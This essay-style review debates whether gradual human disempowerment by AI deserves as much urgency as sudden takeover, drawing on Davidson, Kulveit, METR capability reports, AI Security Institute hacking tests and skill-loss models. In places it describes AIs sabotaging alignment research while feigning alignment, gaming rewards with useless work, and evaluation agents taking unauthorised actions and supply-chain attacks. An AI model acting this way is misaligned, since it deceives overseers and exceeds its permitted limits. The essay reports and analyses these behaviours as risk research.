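He doubts that it would last. While the slow process was still playing out, people would set millions of superintelligent AIs to work on alignment, each thinking more than 100 times as fast as a human. If these AIs were aligned enough to make a little progress, their work would lead to better aligned AIs, which would do better alignment research, and so on. If they were too misaligned to make progress, people would probably wonder why so much research was achieving so little, unless the AIs were sabotaging it and pretending to be aligned. But AIs that did this would be seeking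 power, so the danger would again be a takeover.

Davidson also considers AI that wants a good score on its current task and has no interest in solving alignment. It might submit research that looks good but is useless, but it would not stop people from checking the work more carefully, and once it had its reward it would not bother to hide what it had done. He thinks people would probably notice the problem. He admits that they might fail to fix it, or might solve alignment and then choose not to build AI that is truthful and serves human interests. He thinks the idea of gradual disempowerment is most useful for understanding those scenarios.

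AI could stay only partly aligned for several reasons. Davidson himself raises the possibility that alignment gets harder as AI becomes more intelligent and its work more complex, so that even millions of good researchers never catch up. One of the paper's co-authors expects safer systems to perform much worse than less safe ones. If so, companies might know how to align their AI and still not do it, because a competitor would beat them. This second possibility is a serious problem for the argument, because a huge amount of AI research makes it more likely that someone finds a solution but doesn't make everyone adopt it.

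The two sides also mean different things by "aligned". Kulveit claimed that gradual disempowerment could happen even if AI does what its developer wants and approves of, and resolves conflicts between those wants without terrible mistakes. Many people would call that solved alignment. If he is right, a large workforce of AI researchers might reach this level, conclude that alignment was solved, and leave the danger in place. Davidson disagreed, saying that if AI handled such conflicts as well as a fairly competent human would, he would worry much less about gradual disempowerment than about power-seeking AI.

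### Severity, tractability and benevolent machines

Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, puts sudden risks first mainly because of the harm he expects from them, rather than their timing. In *The best approaches for mitigating "the intelligence curse"*, Greenblatt (2025) discusses gradual disempowerment together with the "intelligence curse", the idea that the powerful lose their reason to look after people once they no longer need those people's labour. He doubts that either would kill huge numbers of people or disempower all humans, although he finds it quite plausible that power would become much more concentrated. He says he focuses on misalignment because he thinks it is pretty likely to disempower everyone, and that war, terrorism or an accidental release of bioweapons could kill many.

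If Greenblatt is right about those likelihoods, his conclusion holds even if the slow and sudden risks are equally urgent. It is also compatible with measures against the slow risk that take little effort. He proposed several after about an hour and a half of work. He thought the problem would be mostly resolved if everyone had an AI representative, an AI system aligned to one person that advises them and acts for them.

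A co-author of *The Intelligence Curse*, the essay that introduced the term, agreed that misalignment is more likely to cause mass deaths and is incredibly urgent. But he thought Greenblatt was overlooking a different kind of work. Some people try to break a clear chain of events that ends in disaster, while others try to preserve the conditions that have kept things going well, such as the match over the last 200 years between the interests of the powerful and those of everyone else. He compared this second kind of work to opposing communism in the 1950s, which he thought was right even before people agreed that market economies would provide better living standards. The comparison shows that vague threats can deserve a response, but it doesn't help determine how large the response should be.

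80,000 Hours lists four objections, which overlap with these arguments. One is the hope that advanced AI will solve the problem by default, which is close to Davidson's fourth premise. Another is the doubt that AI could cause an existential catastrophe without scheming, which resembles Greenblatt's view of the stakes. The other two are that there are no good solutions and that losing control to benevolent machines would not be so bad.

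A lack of good solutions is a reason not to spend a lot of money on any one remedy yet. It is a weaker reason not to do research, because the field is young and people may not have looked hard enough. Citing this lack is also hard to reconcile with hoping that AI will solve the problem by default, since AI could not solve a problem that has no good solutions. The two views are consistent only if solutions exist but humans are unlikely to find them.

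Davidson thinks handing decisions to AI could turn out well, and that Kulveit and colleagues too readily assume it is bad. In his view, humans are often selfish, closed-minded and incompetent, and leaving big decisions to them is like entrusting those decisions to a ten-year-old. If AI were well aligned, refusing to hand over control could be a grave mistake. 80,000 Hours agrees that some forms of apparent disempowerment could look like a utopia, and that humanity might one day choose to leave the future to AI systems it considered worthy descendants. But it worries about a handover that people never intended and few would endorse. For example, AI systems with no conscious experience might gradually replace humans, or fierce competition between digital agents might come to dominate the future. Because it can't rule these out, 80,000 Hours still wants more people to work on clarifying the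 problem.

### Whether the sudden risk would come first

Postponing work on slow risks makes sense only if the sudden danger arrives first, or if the slow process has not yet done lasting damage when researchers turn to it. The sudden danger could plausibly arrive first. An AI system could become able to break into computer networks, or to do most AI research, within a year or two. Replacing people throughout banks, ministries and armies would probably take longer, because it would also require new budgets, contracts and laws. Evidence from late 2026 strengthens the case that AI systems could gain these abilities soon.

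METR, a nonprofit that tests AI systems, investigated how much AI was speeding up research at Anthropic. Mowshowitz (2026) reports in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that METR found capabilities there were advancing roughly twice as fast as from March 2024 to October 2025, with a range of about 1.3 to 3 times. AI probably caused most of the acceleration, and METR saw no bottleneck that would prevent more. Mowshowitz thinks a naive extrapolation puts full recursive self-improvement, in which AI builds better AI without needing human researchers, less than a year away.

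Outsiders cannot fully check these findings. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) states that Anthropic redacted a majority of the evidence METR found most informative. Much of that evidence had several plausible interpretations, so readers would probably disagree about it even if they could see it.

*Updates from METR report* (Davidson, 2026) treats AI progress as a loop in which better AI provides more research labour, more labour increases the total research effort, and more effort produces better AI. After the METR report, Davidson thinks the first link is much stronger than he had believed. He changed his view of the second link less. A roughly twofold speed-up from labour alone rules out the strictest views about bottlenecks, but a shortage of computing power for experiments could still slow progress later. The third link looks only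 a little stronger to him. Overall, he updated strongly towards AI research being fully automated soon and moderately towards an intelligence explosion, in which progress then accelerates all the way to superintelligence, though he considers that explosion far from inevitable.

METR's tests of public models also show fast progress. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) reported that the abilities AI needs for AI research were improving rapidly and becoming harder to measure. METR also measures a model's "time horizon", which is how long a human expert needs for the tasks that the model completes half the time. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), METR's original chart showed the time horizon doubling every four months. The update added much longer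 and more open-ended tasks, and found that some abilities were still improving exponentially.

The trend is more reliable than the individual figures. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) allowed for errors in METR's estimates of how long tasks take humans. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation of the analysis, but a systematic error in the human times could make the horizons themselves too long or too short by a factor of 2.3. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026), which used 228 tasks and 26 AI systems, found that equal proportional increases in time horizon are not equally difficult. Going from 3 minutes to 30 is much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold increases.

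AI's results on tests also differ greatly from its results in ordinary work. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compares estimates based on METR's chart with data on how OpenAI and Google staff use AI. For tasks that AI completes 80% of the time, the estimated task length was 33 times OpenAI's figure and 41 times Google's. METR had given some reasons to expect a gap in *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, which explains that its tasks are mostly in software, machine learning and cybersecurity, and are much "cleaner" than real jobs, which tend to involve other people and have no score that a computer can calculate.

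AI is weaker at judgement too. Newsroom America describes a test from the same update in which models designed new AI evaluations, and METR's staff considered none of them useful. Models also did worse than humans at scoring philosophical arguments. This matters for the claim that AI labour would quickly fix middling alignment, because much alignment research has no easily checked answer. AI could speed up the development of more powerful systems for some time before it helped much to make them safe.

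### Dangerous abilities

The clearest recent evidence of a dangerous AI ability comes from cybersecurity. The UK AI Security Institute's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy, our hardest cyber range* (December 2026) describes a test on a simulated company network with strong security controls and no deliberately planted way in. The two OpenAI models broke in on every completed run without human help, which an earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol, never did. In April of that year, the institute had reported the first success by any model on a much smaller, weakly defended network.

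Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) describes a test in which the conditions favored the model. The institute had switched off the model's cyber safeguards, no security team was watching, and a setup error gave the model a head start. GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 attempts, and the quickest took 5 hours 18 minutes and an estimated $50 of computing. A criminal could not simply repeat this against a real company with the public version, but the cost is so low that safeguards and active defenders now matter a great deal.

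This test measures AI's ability to break into a network rather than any desire to seize power, so on its own it is weak evidence about how likely a takeover is. Other work by the AI Security Institute is more relevant. During a routine cyber evaluation in 2026, AI agents took sustained, unauthorised action against real people and organisations. In simulations, GPT-6 Astra also carried out unauthorised supply-chain attacks, which reach a target through software or suppliers it trusts, more often than OpenAI's previous models did. Exceeding instructions during a hacking task is still far from planning to take over the world, but a takeover would require both capability and a willingness to ignore limits, and researchers have now observed some of each.

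All of this supports giving sudden risks urgent attention, but it is much weaker evidence about diffuse ones. None of these tests measures whether voters, workers or officials are losing influence, and a model that can hack a network cannot necessarily run a pension system. Naam's figures suggest that AI may replace people more slowly than the charts imply. That would give society longer to adapt, but the outcome could still be the same.

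Fast progress also weakens the argument for postponing. Davidson's third premise requires a process slow enough to study and correct, but if AI development speeds up, gradual disempowerment may speed up with it. In his response to METR's assessment, Davidson wrote that automating AI research would make progress two to three times faster even without an intelligence explosion, and that "we can't handle that". He wasn't discussing gradual disempowerment there, but if society can't handle progress at that speed, it is harder to be confident that people will carefully study and fix the slow problem once it appears. Anyone who expects a takeover soon because AI is improving quickly should also expect less time to deal with other problems.

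### The bar for deserving work, and the road to a coup

Even if gradual disempowerment is less likely than takeover, it may deserve more work than it gets. In the discussion of Davidson's notes, one of Kulveit's co-authors objected that comparing gradual disempowerment with power-seeking AI and coups sets too high a bar, and that the relevant test is whether it is plausible enough to be worth considering. Davidson replied "Yeah fair" and qualified his text.

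Davidson's estimate can even support more work on gradual disempowerment. If researchers divided their effort by probability, odds of ten to one would give it about 9%, three times the upper estimate of its current share of AI safety staff. This would be a poor way to set budgets, because the estimate is a guess about the purest version of the risk, and effort should also depend on urgency and tractability. Still, someone who accepts Davidson's number needs the argument for postponing, or something like it, to justify the current split.

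The other direct reply is that gradual erosion makes sudden catastrophes easier. Someone who wants to stage a coup today needs soldiers, officials and engineers, and any of them might refuse. As machines take over their jobs, their refusal matters less. An *Intelligence Curse* co-author, replying to Greenblatt, described AI-enabled coups as the most sudden and dramatic result the same incentives could produce. Gradual erosion would also make an AI takeover more dangerous. One participant in the discussion of Davidson's notes argued that if people remained economically indispensable, even fairly serious misalignment might not be catastrophic. Another added that even terrible governments have mostly not starved or killed a large fraction of their citizens, because they needed those people.

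The mechanism is plausible, despite some historical exceptions, and it should matter to people who care only about sudden risks. But it doesn't justify every kind of work on diffuse risks. Keeping humans in the army and civil service posts where a refusal could stop a coup might reduce both kinds of risk, while research on addictive media would probably do little to prevent a coup. And if AI becomes capable of a takeover while most people still have their jobs, slowing job losses will not have prevented it.

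## The case for treating diffuse risks as equally urgent

Those who consider diffuse risks equally urgent think AI could weaken the skills, institutions, bargaining power and shared knowledge that a society needs to notice a harm and reverse it. They therefore doubt that people will still be able to respond to gradual disempowerment once they can see it clearly, as the argument for postponing assumes. Workers whose employer treats them badly can usually strike, sue, vote for a different government or talk to a newspaper. If AI makes strikes harmless to employers and voters easier to mislead while it is causing harm, people who wait to respond will have fewer ways to reverse that harm.

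People hold this position in stronger and weaker forms. Kasirzadeh wants researchers to keep studying how superintelligence could fail, but to give equal attention to how social harms compound into existential threats. David Duvenaud, a University of Toronto computer scientist and one of Kulveit's co-authors, goes further. According to the Schwartz Reisman Institute's *Are humans becoming obsolete?*, he wrote in the *Guardian* that AI quietly outcompeting people is a subtler and more immediate danger than the rogue takeovers AI labs are trying to prevent. Another co-author writes in an essay for Imagining the Digital Future (2026) that humanity could go extinct by either route, and that extinction could be more likely than not. Which risk ranks higher matters less to him because his main remedy, an international ban on developing more powerful AI, would address both.

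Mowshowitz, in *The Risk of Gradual Disempowerment from AI*, divides the problem into two phases. People first have to solve alignment and prevent catastrophic misuse, and then have to stay in control of a world full of AI that is better than they are at nearly everything. He expects success in the first phase to lead by default to a slow loss of control in the second, which humans would probably not survive for long. Like Davidson, he thinks the sudden danger comes first. But he knows of no good solution for the second phase, and thinks that stopping people from using AI would take far more coordination than stopping companies from developing it. Work on such a hard problem may need to start early, even if the problem arrives later.

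### How the losses feed each other

In an interview with 80,000 Hours, Duvenaud suggests that hiring people may stop being worth the trouble. He accepts in principle economists' usual answer to fears of mass unemployment, which is that there is always more useful work to do, so people can find jobs at some wage. But firms wouldn't want to hire 12-year-olds even for a dollar an hour, and he expects people to see a human surgeon in much the same way once machines are better at surgery. Investors would then have little reason to put money into educating people.

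Governments would change too. Duvenaud thinks Western states have treated their citizens well for the last 200 or 300 years because freedom and private property were the best way to produce growth. Without wages, citizens would depend on payments from the state and could get richer only by winning larger ones. Many people might become full-time activists. Politics would be less stable, and governments that found ways to limit their citizens' influence would have an advantage over others.

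Culture is the least familiar part of the argument. In the past, groups with harmful enough customs tended to die out or adopt better ones. Duvenaud's extreme example is the Cathars, a medieval Christian sect that he says believed in no violence and no sex. This pressure kept culture roughly compatible with people staying alive and productive. Davidson, who disagrees with much of the paper, agrees that the pressure would disappear once AI did the work. Ideas that harmed people could then spread without making the societies that adopted them poorer.

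Each of these losses makes the others harder to repair. Suppose voters want a law to protect jobs. Kulveit and colleagues point out that companies that profit from replacing workers have a reason to lobby against it and sway public opinion, and that replacing more workers gives them more money to do so. A state that gets most of its revenue from taxing AI profits has less reason to listen to voters. It can also use AI to influence what they believe, which makes it harder for them to organise.

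David Krueger, another co-author, objected that Davidson had examined the economy in isolation, and thought feedback between the systems could easily work against human power. Davidson answered that the paper had left him unsure why the three systems, which start out in good condition, wouldn't keep each other that way, though he did not claim they certainly would.

Feedback can amplify good changes as well as bad ones, so it doesn't settle which of them is right. Much depends on whether AI weakens one system at a time or all of them at once. If only the economy stopped needing people, a government that still depended on human soldiers and officials would have good reason to tax companies and share out the money. If the army and the civil service were automated in the same decade as the economy, the government would lose that reason just when people needed the money. Kulveit and colleagues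 describe the links between these systems but do not estimate their strength, so their argument makes a downward spiral plausible without showing that it is likely.

### The shell game

Kulveit accuses many specialists of playing a "shell game", in which each accepts that AI will weaken the system they study but relies on another system to protect people. An economist might accept that wages will vanish, but expect the government to redistribute the profits. A political scientist might accept that the government will stop needing taxpayers, but expect a democratic culture to restrain it. Someone who studies culture might accept that AI will write most of what people read, but expect people to keep control because they have the money. Each answer is reasonable if the other systems still work for humans, but nobody has explained why they would.

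The charge is a useful test, but it doesn't refute every answer of this kind. Systems that depend on each other can be stable for a long time. For example, courts protect property, and people with property pay for the courts. A specialist can also answer the charge by showing that one of the three systems would hold up without support from the other two. Davidson tries to do this with the economy. He thinks people will keep their wealth, and that their influence over culture and the state will mostly follow from it.

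### Who would own the economy

In *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment*, Davidson accepts that people will no longer earn wages. If AIs earn nothing either, all income goes to the owners of capital, who are human. If AIs do earn wages, competition may push those wages down to the cost of running them, because companies can quickly make more computing power, leaving the AIs nothing to save. If they earn more than that, governments can tax their income at over 50% and give the money to people. Davidson expects economic power to stay in human hands but become much more concentrated, because only a small fraction of people own much capital.

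Kulveit replied that it is hard to own a steady share of an economy during radical technological change, because an ordinary index fund may miss the companies that come to matter most. He added that property rights, which many people in the United States and Britain take for granted, last only as long as the state enforces them. Taxes also depend on state enforcement. This defence of human wealth therefore relies on the state continuing to serve humans, and Kulveit objects to that kind of answer.

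Davidson asked why people would depend on the state more than they do now. Duvenaud answered that someone who loses their savings but can still work doesn't starve, while a pensioner who loses their pension might. This seems right. In an economy without human jobs, everyone would be in the pensioner's position, and a single bad government could do damage that people could not recover from by working.

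Duvenaud also pointed out that most people in the United States and Canada at the time had no legal way to invest in OpenAI, Anthropic or xAI, however good their advice, largely because of rules meant to protect consumers. Anthropic has since sold shares to the public, so the example is partly out of date, but private investors had already collected the early gains.

Another participant objected that such rules restrict AIs at least as much as people, so they give AIs no advantage. Duvenaud suggested that AIs inside a successful company could copy themselves quickly and build on their lead. The participant didn't see why people with the same access and help from AI couldn't keep up. Davidson concluded that unequal access would favour the humans who are allowed to invest. The objection seems stronger than Duvenaud's reply, because restricted access suggests that a small group of humans will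 become very rich, not that all humans will lose out. But people outside that group could lose about as much influence as they would if all humans lost out.

Davidson's claim that AI wages will end up close to running costs is less secure. One critic said the same reasoning would prove that companies can never grow, since competition should make them spend everything they earn. But some companies earn more than their costs, reinvest the difference, and keep their lead because large firms produce more cheaply or because customers want to use what others use. The critic also thought AI businesses would be hard to tax. An AI-run company could buy far more chips than its customers needed and record them as a business cost, which would direct the economy towards machines without creating taxable income. Davidson found this idea distinctive and agreed that it would avoid the tax, but he still expected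 his claim about wages to hold.

### Who would shape culture

Davidson expects AI to produce most of what people read and watch, but thinks people would still decide what succeeds, because they would have the money to spend. Those who fell for addictive or harmful content would visibly do badly and lose status. Others, including later generations, would copy the people who were flourishing.

Kulveit thinks this treats culture too much like an ordinary market. Economists usually take consumers' preferences as given, but culture largely creates those preferences. Whoever produces most of the culture therefore also influences what people want to buy. His example is a group of anonymous accounts in right-wing discussion on US Twitter, run by people in India and Pakistan with almost no economic power. He says they influence what Elon Musk thinks, even though Musk is more than ten million times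 richer. Davidson answered that the comparison is imperfect because humans would own the AIs that make culture. He also thought that an idea that made people much less effective, for example by keeping them constantly on their phones, would reduce their influence and so spread less.

Human ownership of AIs may not help much, however. Duvenaud pointed out that people already produce clickbait for money, and that the owners of future AIs might be shareholders in companies that compete to produce the most of it. Viewers often regret the time they spend on short videos, and the creators know this, but any creator who switches to something more educational loses views. Giving every creator a perfectly aligned AI would not remove that incentive.

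Another participant in the discussion was more hopeful, citing the aristocrats of the French court, who read Voltaire despite his hostility to their privileges because none of the writers who flattered them were as witty. AI would make witty writing easy to produce. Even if groups that favour human control paid for only 1% of the AIs producing content and their opponents paid for the rest, both sides might produce equally entertaining material, and people would choose the message they preferred. This is a good reply to the fear that anti-human propaganda will overwhelm people. It is less reassuring about clickbait, which people already choose because it appeals to them and later regret.

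Davidson also doubted that culture would change as much as the pessimistic scenarios require, because radical change often happens when an older generation dies, and he expects people to live much longer. A critic replied that older people mostly lose their influence well before they die, as they stop working and lose touch with the people who produce culture. The critic thought the same would happen to almost everyone.

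### Who would control the state

Davidson accepts that a state which no longer needs its citizens' work may stop serving them, but he doesn't see why the people at the top would also lose power. Kulveit responds by considering whom a government's AI systems would obey. If they were aligned with the state as an institution, he argues, politicians would end up approving whatever the systems prepared, and no human would have real power. If they obeyed one person, such as the US president, the republic would become a personal dictatorship, which both the state and its citizens would fight.

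Davidson asked why leaders wouldn't see the first outcome coming and change the AI's goals, and why an AI aligned with the state wouldn't pursue the state's official purposes, which include protecting its people. Kulveit's choice between two outcomes also leaves out a third, in which government AI could answer to several people who check one another, much as officials now answer to ministers, courts and parliament. That would keep humans in control, provided they still had the time and skill to check the AI's work.

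Kulveit uses the British monarch as an example of someone with formal authority but no real authority. Officials collect taxes in the king's name, but he cannot spend them. The monarchy lost its power partly through violence, which weakens it as an example of a smooth decline. Another participant in the discussion offered an explanation that fits Kulveit's argument better, which is that medieval kings depended on powerful nobles, who tolerated them partly because the royal court settled disputes that might otherwise have led to bloodshed. Kings lost this justification as they moved towards absolute power. If rulers keep power by doing something other powerful people need, then a president may also become dispensable once AI settles disputes better.

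Duvenaud prefers to compare humanity with the English aristocracy. In a passage Rob Wiblin quotes in his introduction to the interview, Duvenaud says that aristocrats owned all the land, had the political connections and could see what was happening, yet mostly missed out on the new wealth of the Industrial Revolution. This is a better example than the kings because it doesn't depend on an execution or a coup. It is also directly relevant to Davidson's hope that today's owners of capital will keep their position.

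Matthew Barnett, commenting on Kulveit and colleagues' paper, suggested that a gradual and peaceful loss of human power might be good from an impartial point of view, since people generally don't regard the decline of the aristocracy as a bad thing. But the aristocrats' descendants could still work, vote and share in the growing wealth. Humans who lost power to AI might have none of these options, and would then depend on the goodwill of the people or AIs in charge.

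Mowshowitz agrees with nearly all of the paper but thinks it overstates the link between taxes and political representation. In his view, ordinary people have little influence now, and what they have comes from their ability to strike, vote, rebel or not show up to work. If he is right, keeping people as taxpayers would do little to protect them, and automating the jobs they can now refuse to do would matter more.

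### Trading away long-term control

Davidson expects well-informed leaders to avoid losing control. Krueger thinks they might give it up knowingly. In his example, a leader accepts a hundred years of wealth and power and lets an AI do as it pleases afterwards. The deal could also tempt people who care about the distant future. If one company grows faster by letting AI make all its decisions, a more patient rival that refuses to do the same could go out of business and have no say in the future it was trying to protect. Krueger compares this competitive pressure to the need to stay solvent.

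Borretti calls something similar the weak version of disempowerment in *The Education of a Doomer*. It resembles the prisoner's dilemma, in which each side does better by defecting whatever the other does, but both would be better off if neither defected. In the strong version, people hand over power willingly because they correctly believe AI is wiser and more moral than they are. Borretti finds the weak version easy to believe and has gradually come to take the strong one seriously. Only the weak version clearly supports treating the problem as urgent, because the strong one might be the kind of handover that Davidson would welcome.

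Davidson imagined a similar bargain while looking for the best case against his own view. People might compete for a larger share of what humans control, even as humans control less overall. Someone might double their share of human wealth from 1% to 2% while humans' share of all wealth falls from 100% to 40%. They would then own 0.8% of all wealth instead of 1%, but they would be richer relative to other people. Davidson also considered a group that accepts a 1% higher chance of doom in the long run in exchange for 5% more status over the next 20 years. He doubted most people would agree to this, since they would expect to live a long time and would have more to lose once a very good life was guaranteed.

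A few leaders who deal with each other repeatedly might be able to agree not to make such trades. Krueger replied that they would also have to agree on how to divide the gains from cooperating, and there is usually no clearly correct way to do that. For example, the United States and China could both prefer a slower race and still fail to agree on how large a lead either may keep. Krueger thinks the AI arms race shows that leaders are already sacrificing the future for an advantage now. The race is fairly good evidence that they will take risks to stay ahead. But many of them may believe the risk is small, so it doesn't show that they would accept a loss of control they knew was coming.

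### The perfect storm

Kasirzadeh's scenario for 2040 gives a different reason to address slow harms now. In it, a cyberattack on three continents' power grids causes an irreversible collapse. She calls the scenario "the perfect storm MISTER", after manipulation, insecurity, surveillance and the erosion of trust, economic destabilisation, and rights infringement. None of these harms would have to be an existential threat by itself.

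The damage builds up over many years. AI assistants manipulate people and adjust to how each person responds, and every success makes the next attempt easier. Governments expand surveillance, and when citizens resist, they expand it further, until many people censor themselves. The richest 0.1% come to control more than 70% of the world's wealth. Plans for a universal basic income fall short because companies resist the taxes that would pay for it. The world economy splits into one bloc led by the United States and another centred on China, each with its own technology and financial system. Criminals take over poorly secured household devices and join them into networks that can attack power grids.

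By the time the attack comes, this damage has made it much harder to restore power, calm the public or get help from abroad. AI faults that once seemed minor also spread to hospitals and communication networks.

Kasirzadeh analyses diffuse AI risks with methods from the study of complex systems. A small disturbance spreads through the connections between systems, feedback amplifies it, and the whole system changes abruptly once it passes some threshold, as a glass shatters under increasing pressure. One objection is that nobody could predict or track so many interacting harms. She replies that the complexity is realistic and shows what to monitor, but acknowledges that researchers still have to build models of these interactions and test them against historical data.

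The scenario's likelihood is also hard to estimate, because so many things have to go wrong and Kasirzadeh argues that the five harms are not independent. If they were independent and each had a 30% chance of becoming severe, the chance of all five would be only about 0.2%. If the first had a 30% chance and each later one a 70% chance once the previous ones had happened, the chance of all five would be about 7%. These numbers are only illustrative, but they show that the case depends heavily on how strongly the harms are linked, as it does for Kulveit's three systems. Even if all five harms became severe, they might not cause a permanent collapse.

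This story ends with a sudden event, and Duvenaud expects something similar. He thinks the most likely course is gradual disempowerment for a while, perhaps until machines have replaced much of the military, followed by a faster loss of control such as a coup. If so, work on the slow damage would have to happen before the sudden event and could not wait until the acute dangers had passed.

### Takeover sceptics who fear slow harm

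Others worry about slow harm because they find a takeover unlikely. In *Extinction-level capitalism*, Butterick argues that AI will gradually corrode liberal democracy if it works as intended, because it amplifies existing trends such as the concentration of capital. He thinks this risk deserves more attention because it doesn't require a malfunction or bad intentions. A risk that needs fewer conditions is more likely, other things being equal. But a weaker democracy is much less extreme than the permanent loss of humanity's potential, and would lead to that loss only under further conditions.

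Skorburg (2026), in *Will AI Harm Us?*, bases a similar view on the difference between what AI can do and how reliably it does it. He contrasts AI agents with Waymo's driverless taxis, which first operated in parts of suburban Phoenix with new roads and predictable sunshine. The cars were reliable there, so Waymo could use them on real roads to collect the data it needed for harder conditions. By June 2026 they had driven more than 270 million miles without a human driver, with 82% fewer injury crashes than human drivers on the same roads. Companies did almost the opposite with AI agents, releasing them with impressive abilities but poor reliability. Skorburg thinks this gap protects people from a takeover for now. He expects it to close mostly because people will rebuild their work around AI, and that rebuilding worries him more than a rebellion. For instance, an office might refuse any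 request that doesn't fit a standard form because its AI handles exceptions badly.

In *AI as Normal Technology* (Knight First Amendment Institute, 2025), Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor compare AI with electricity and the internet, which transformed society, and reject the idea that it is something like a separate species that might become superintelligent. If they are right, AI's worst effects are more likely to come from how people and institutions use it than from an AI that seizes power. The history of the internet suggests that such effects can build up over decades.

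The evidence from late 2026 supports only part of the claim about reliability. The gap still seems large in ordinary work, judging by Naam's data on how staff at OpenAI and Google use AI. But GPT-6.2 Astra broke into the AI Security Institute's test network on every attempt, though under favourable conditions. AI appears to be most reliable at tasks where a computer can check the result, such as hacking, and an AI trying to seize power might need that skill more than it needs to be good at office work. Unreliability is therefore weaker protection against a takeover than it was when agents failed at most long tasks of any kind, although a takeover would also involve many messy problems that no computer can score.

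Skorburg's slow harm also differs from Kulveit's. Raymond Douglas, another co-author of the gradual disempowerment paper, told Woodhouse in *The Slow Way* that if AI gets capable enough, "there won't be anything that only humans can do". The harm Skorburg fears can begin much earlier, while AI is still unreliable. In an extreme example from *Slopworld 2035*, a story about mediocre AI, a company finds its AI agents too unreliable to design buildings and secretly uses a traditional algorithm instead. The residents end up with black mould, huge air-conditioning bills and rooms too narrow for their purpose. Such bad automation could do a lot of damage, but society would still need people's skills, so they would keep some of the bargaining power that Kulveit and colleagues expect them to lose. Evidence that AI is unreliable therefore makes Skorburg's worry more pressing and Kulveit's less immediate.

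## Can a slow loss of control be undone?

Davidson's argument for postponing work on slow risks assumes that people could still regain their influence over the economy, the state and culture after noticing that AI was taking it away, if most of them wanted it back. A slow loss might then be serious but temporary. But if they could not regain their influence, the loss could be an existential catastrophe even though nobody died.

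*How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* counts a slow loss of control as permanent disempowerment only if people have no realistic means left of restoring their influence. Influence here means being able to set important goals, challenge decisions and change the arrangements under which AI operates. It doesn't require supervising every decision. Permanence is hard to prove. A country that has not recovered after fifty years may still recover later, so anyone who claims it never will has to explain what prevents each realistic means of recovery.

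Several things could make a slow loss of control hard to undo. People may have forgotten how to do the work that AI took over. Hospitals, banks and ministries may have reorganised around AI so thoroughly that they can't run without it. A company or country that goes back to slower, more expensive human labour may lose out to rivals that don't. And people whose work nobody needs can't press their demands by going on strike. Any of these could contribute to lock-in, a state of affairs that has become too costly or too well defended to change.

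### The reversibility threshold

*Policy Myopia as a Mechanism of Gradual Disempowerment in Post-AGI Governance* (Sahoo, 2026) proposes a "reversibility threshold", a point beyond which a society can't rebuild lost human capacity through its normal institutions. The threshold is mainly economic. Before that point, a government can still find the money and experts to retrain its officials. Beyond it, retraining would remain physically possible, but it would cost so much compared with using more AI that no institution would choose to pay for it.

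Sahoo's model tracks the capacity of human institutions to question and change what AI systems recommend. Each year, this capacity shrinks in proportion to the share of decisions the institutions delegate, and it shrinks further if officials don't use their skills. The baseline rates are 8% and 9%, so an institution that delegated everything would lose 17% of its remaining capacity a year. It would cross the threshold after 15 to 20 years, or after 40 to 50 years with lower rates and 8 to 12 with higher ones.

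Sahoo concludes that the threshold exists whichever rates one assumes. But the published equation has no term for training, hiring or any other way to regain capacity, so capacity can fall or stay level but never rise. The model can't show that recovery is impossible, because it rules out recovery from the start. The range of 8 to 50 years shows how much the answer depends on the assumed rates, which Sahoo takes from studies of subjects as different as prison privatisation and memory.

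The paper's historical test doesn't help much either. Sahoo reports that US federal spending on prevention and long-term planning fell from $150 billion in 2007 to $92 billion in 2024, and from about 86% of all federal spending to about 52%. The percentages can't be right, because the federal government spent well over $2 trillion in 2007, and $150 billion is less than a tenth of that.

The reversibility threshold is a useful concept, but nobody has yet measured it in any real society. According to *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026), Kulveit and colleagues list the search for such tipping points among their research priorities. The agency scale in *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* has no calibrated values and no threshold.

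Park, Kim and Han (2026), in *The enrichment paradox*, offer a more detailed model, which does allow for relearning. In it, H is a person's skill, from 0 to 1, and D is the share of the work they hand to AI. Skill changes according to

dH/dt = α(H + ε)(1 − H)(1 − D) − βHD

The first part of the equation is learning, which happens only on the work people still do themselves and is faster for those who already know something. The second part is forgetting, which increases with delegation. α and β are the speeds of learning and forgetting, and ε, set at 0.01, lets someone with no skill begin to learn. In a second equation, people delegate more when the AI is better than they are and when others delegate.

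This produces two stable outcomes, one with full skill and no delegation, and one with no skill and total delegation. Which one people end up in depends on how good the AI is. In simulations, average skill stays above 0.80 while the AI's ability is below 0.80 on the same scale. It settles at about 0.59 when the AI reaches 0.85 and at 0.16 when it reaches 0.90, so a small improvement in AI can make human skill collapse.

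Park and colleagues describe the unskilled state as almost impossible to leave, with a recovery time of around 1/(αε), or 100/α. But their own equation implies a much faster recovery if people stop delegating altogether. Learning starts slowly but speeds up as skill returns, and people get from no skill to half of full skill in about 4.6/α. With a learning rate α of 0.5 a year, that would take about 9 years rather than 200. In this model, people stay unskilled mostly because they keep delegating. Someone who has lost a skill has good reason to use an AI that is better at it, and so never gets the practice needed to regain it.

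Nobody has observed the failed recovery that the model predicts. Park and colleagues set the forgetting rate for each of four fields from a single result, and they acknowledge that this leaves no data to test the model with. They also fitted it to mathematics scores in 15 countries between 2003 and 2022, using internet adoption as a stand-in for delegation. The fit is close, but much else changed in those countries' schools over the two decades, and the data don't show what happens when a country takes the technology away.

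### When the two lines cross

A simpler example, with invented numbers, shows why the speed of the process matters less than it first seems to. Suppose a society's correction capacity, meaning its ability to notice a harm and reverse it, starts at 100, and reversing the loss of influence would take an effort of 40 on the same scale. At that point, society could easily fix the problem. Now suppose capacity falls by 5% a year as people lose skills and bargaining power, while the required effort rises by 5% a year as more of the economy comes to depend on AI.

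| Year | Capacity (5% a year) | Effort needed (5%) | Capacity (2% a year) | Effort needed (2%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100 | 40 | 100 | 40 |
| 5 | 77 | 51 | 90 | 44 |
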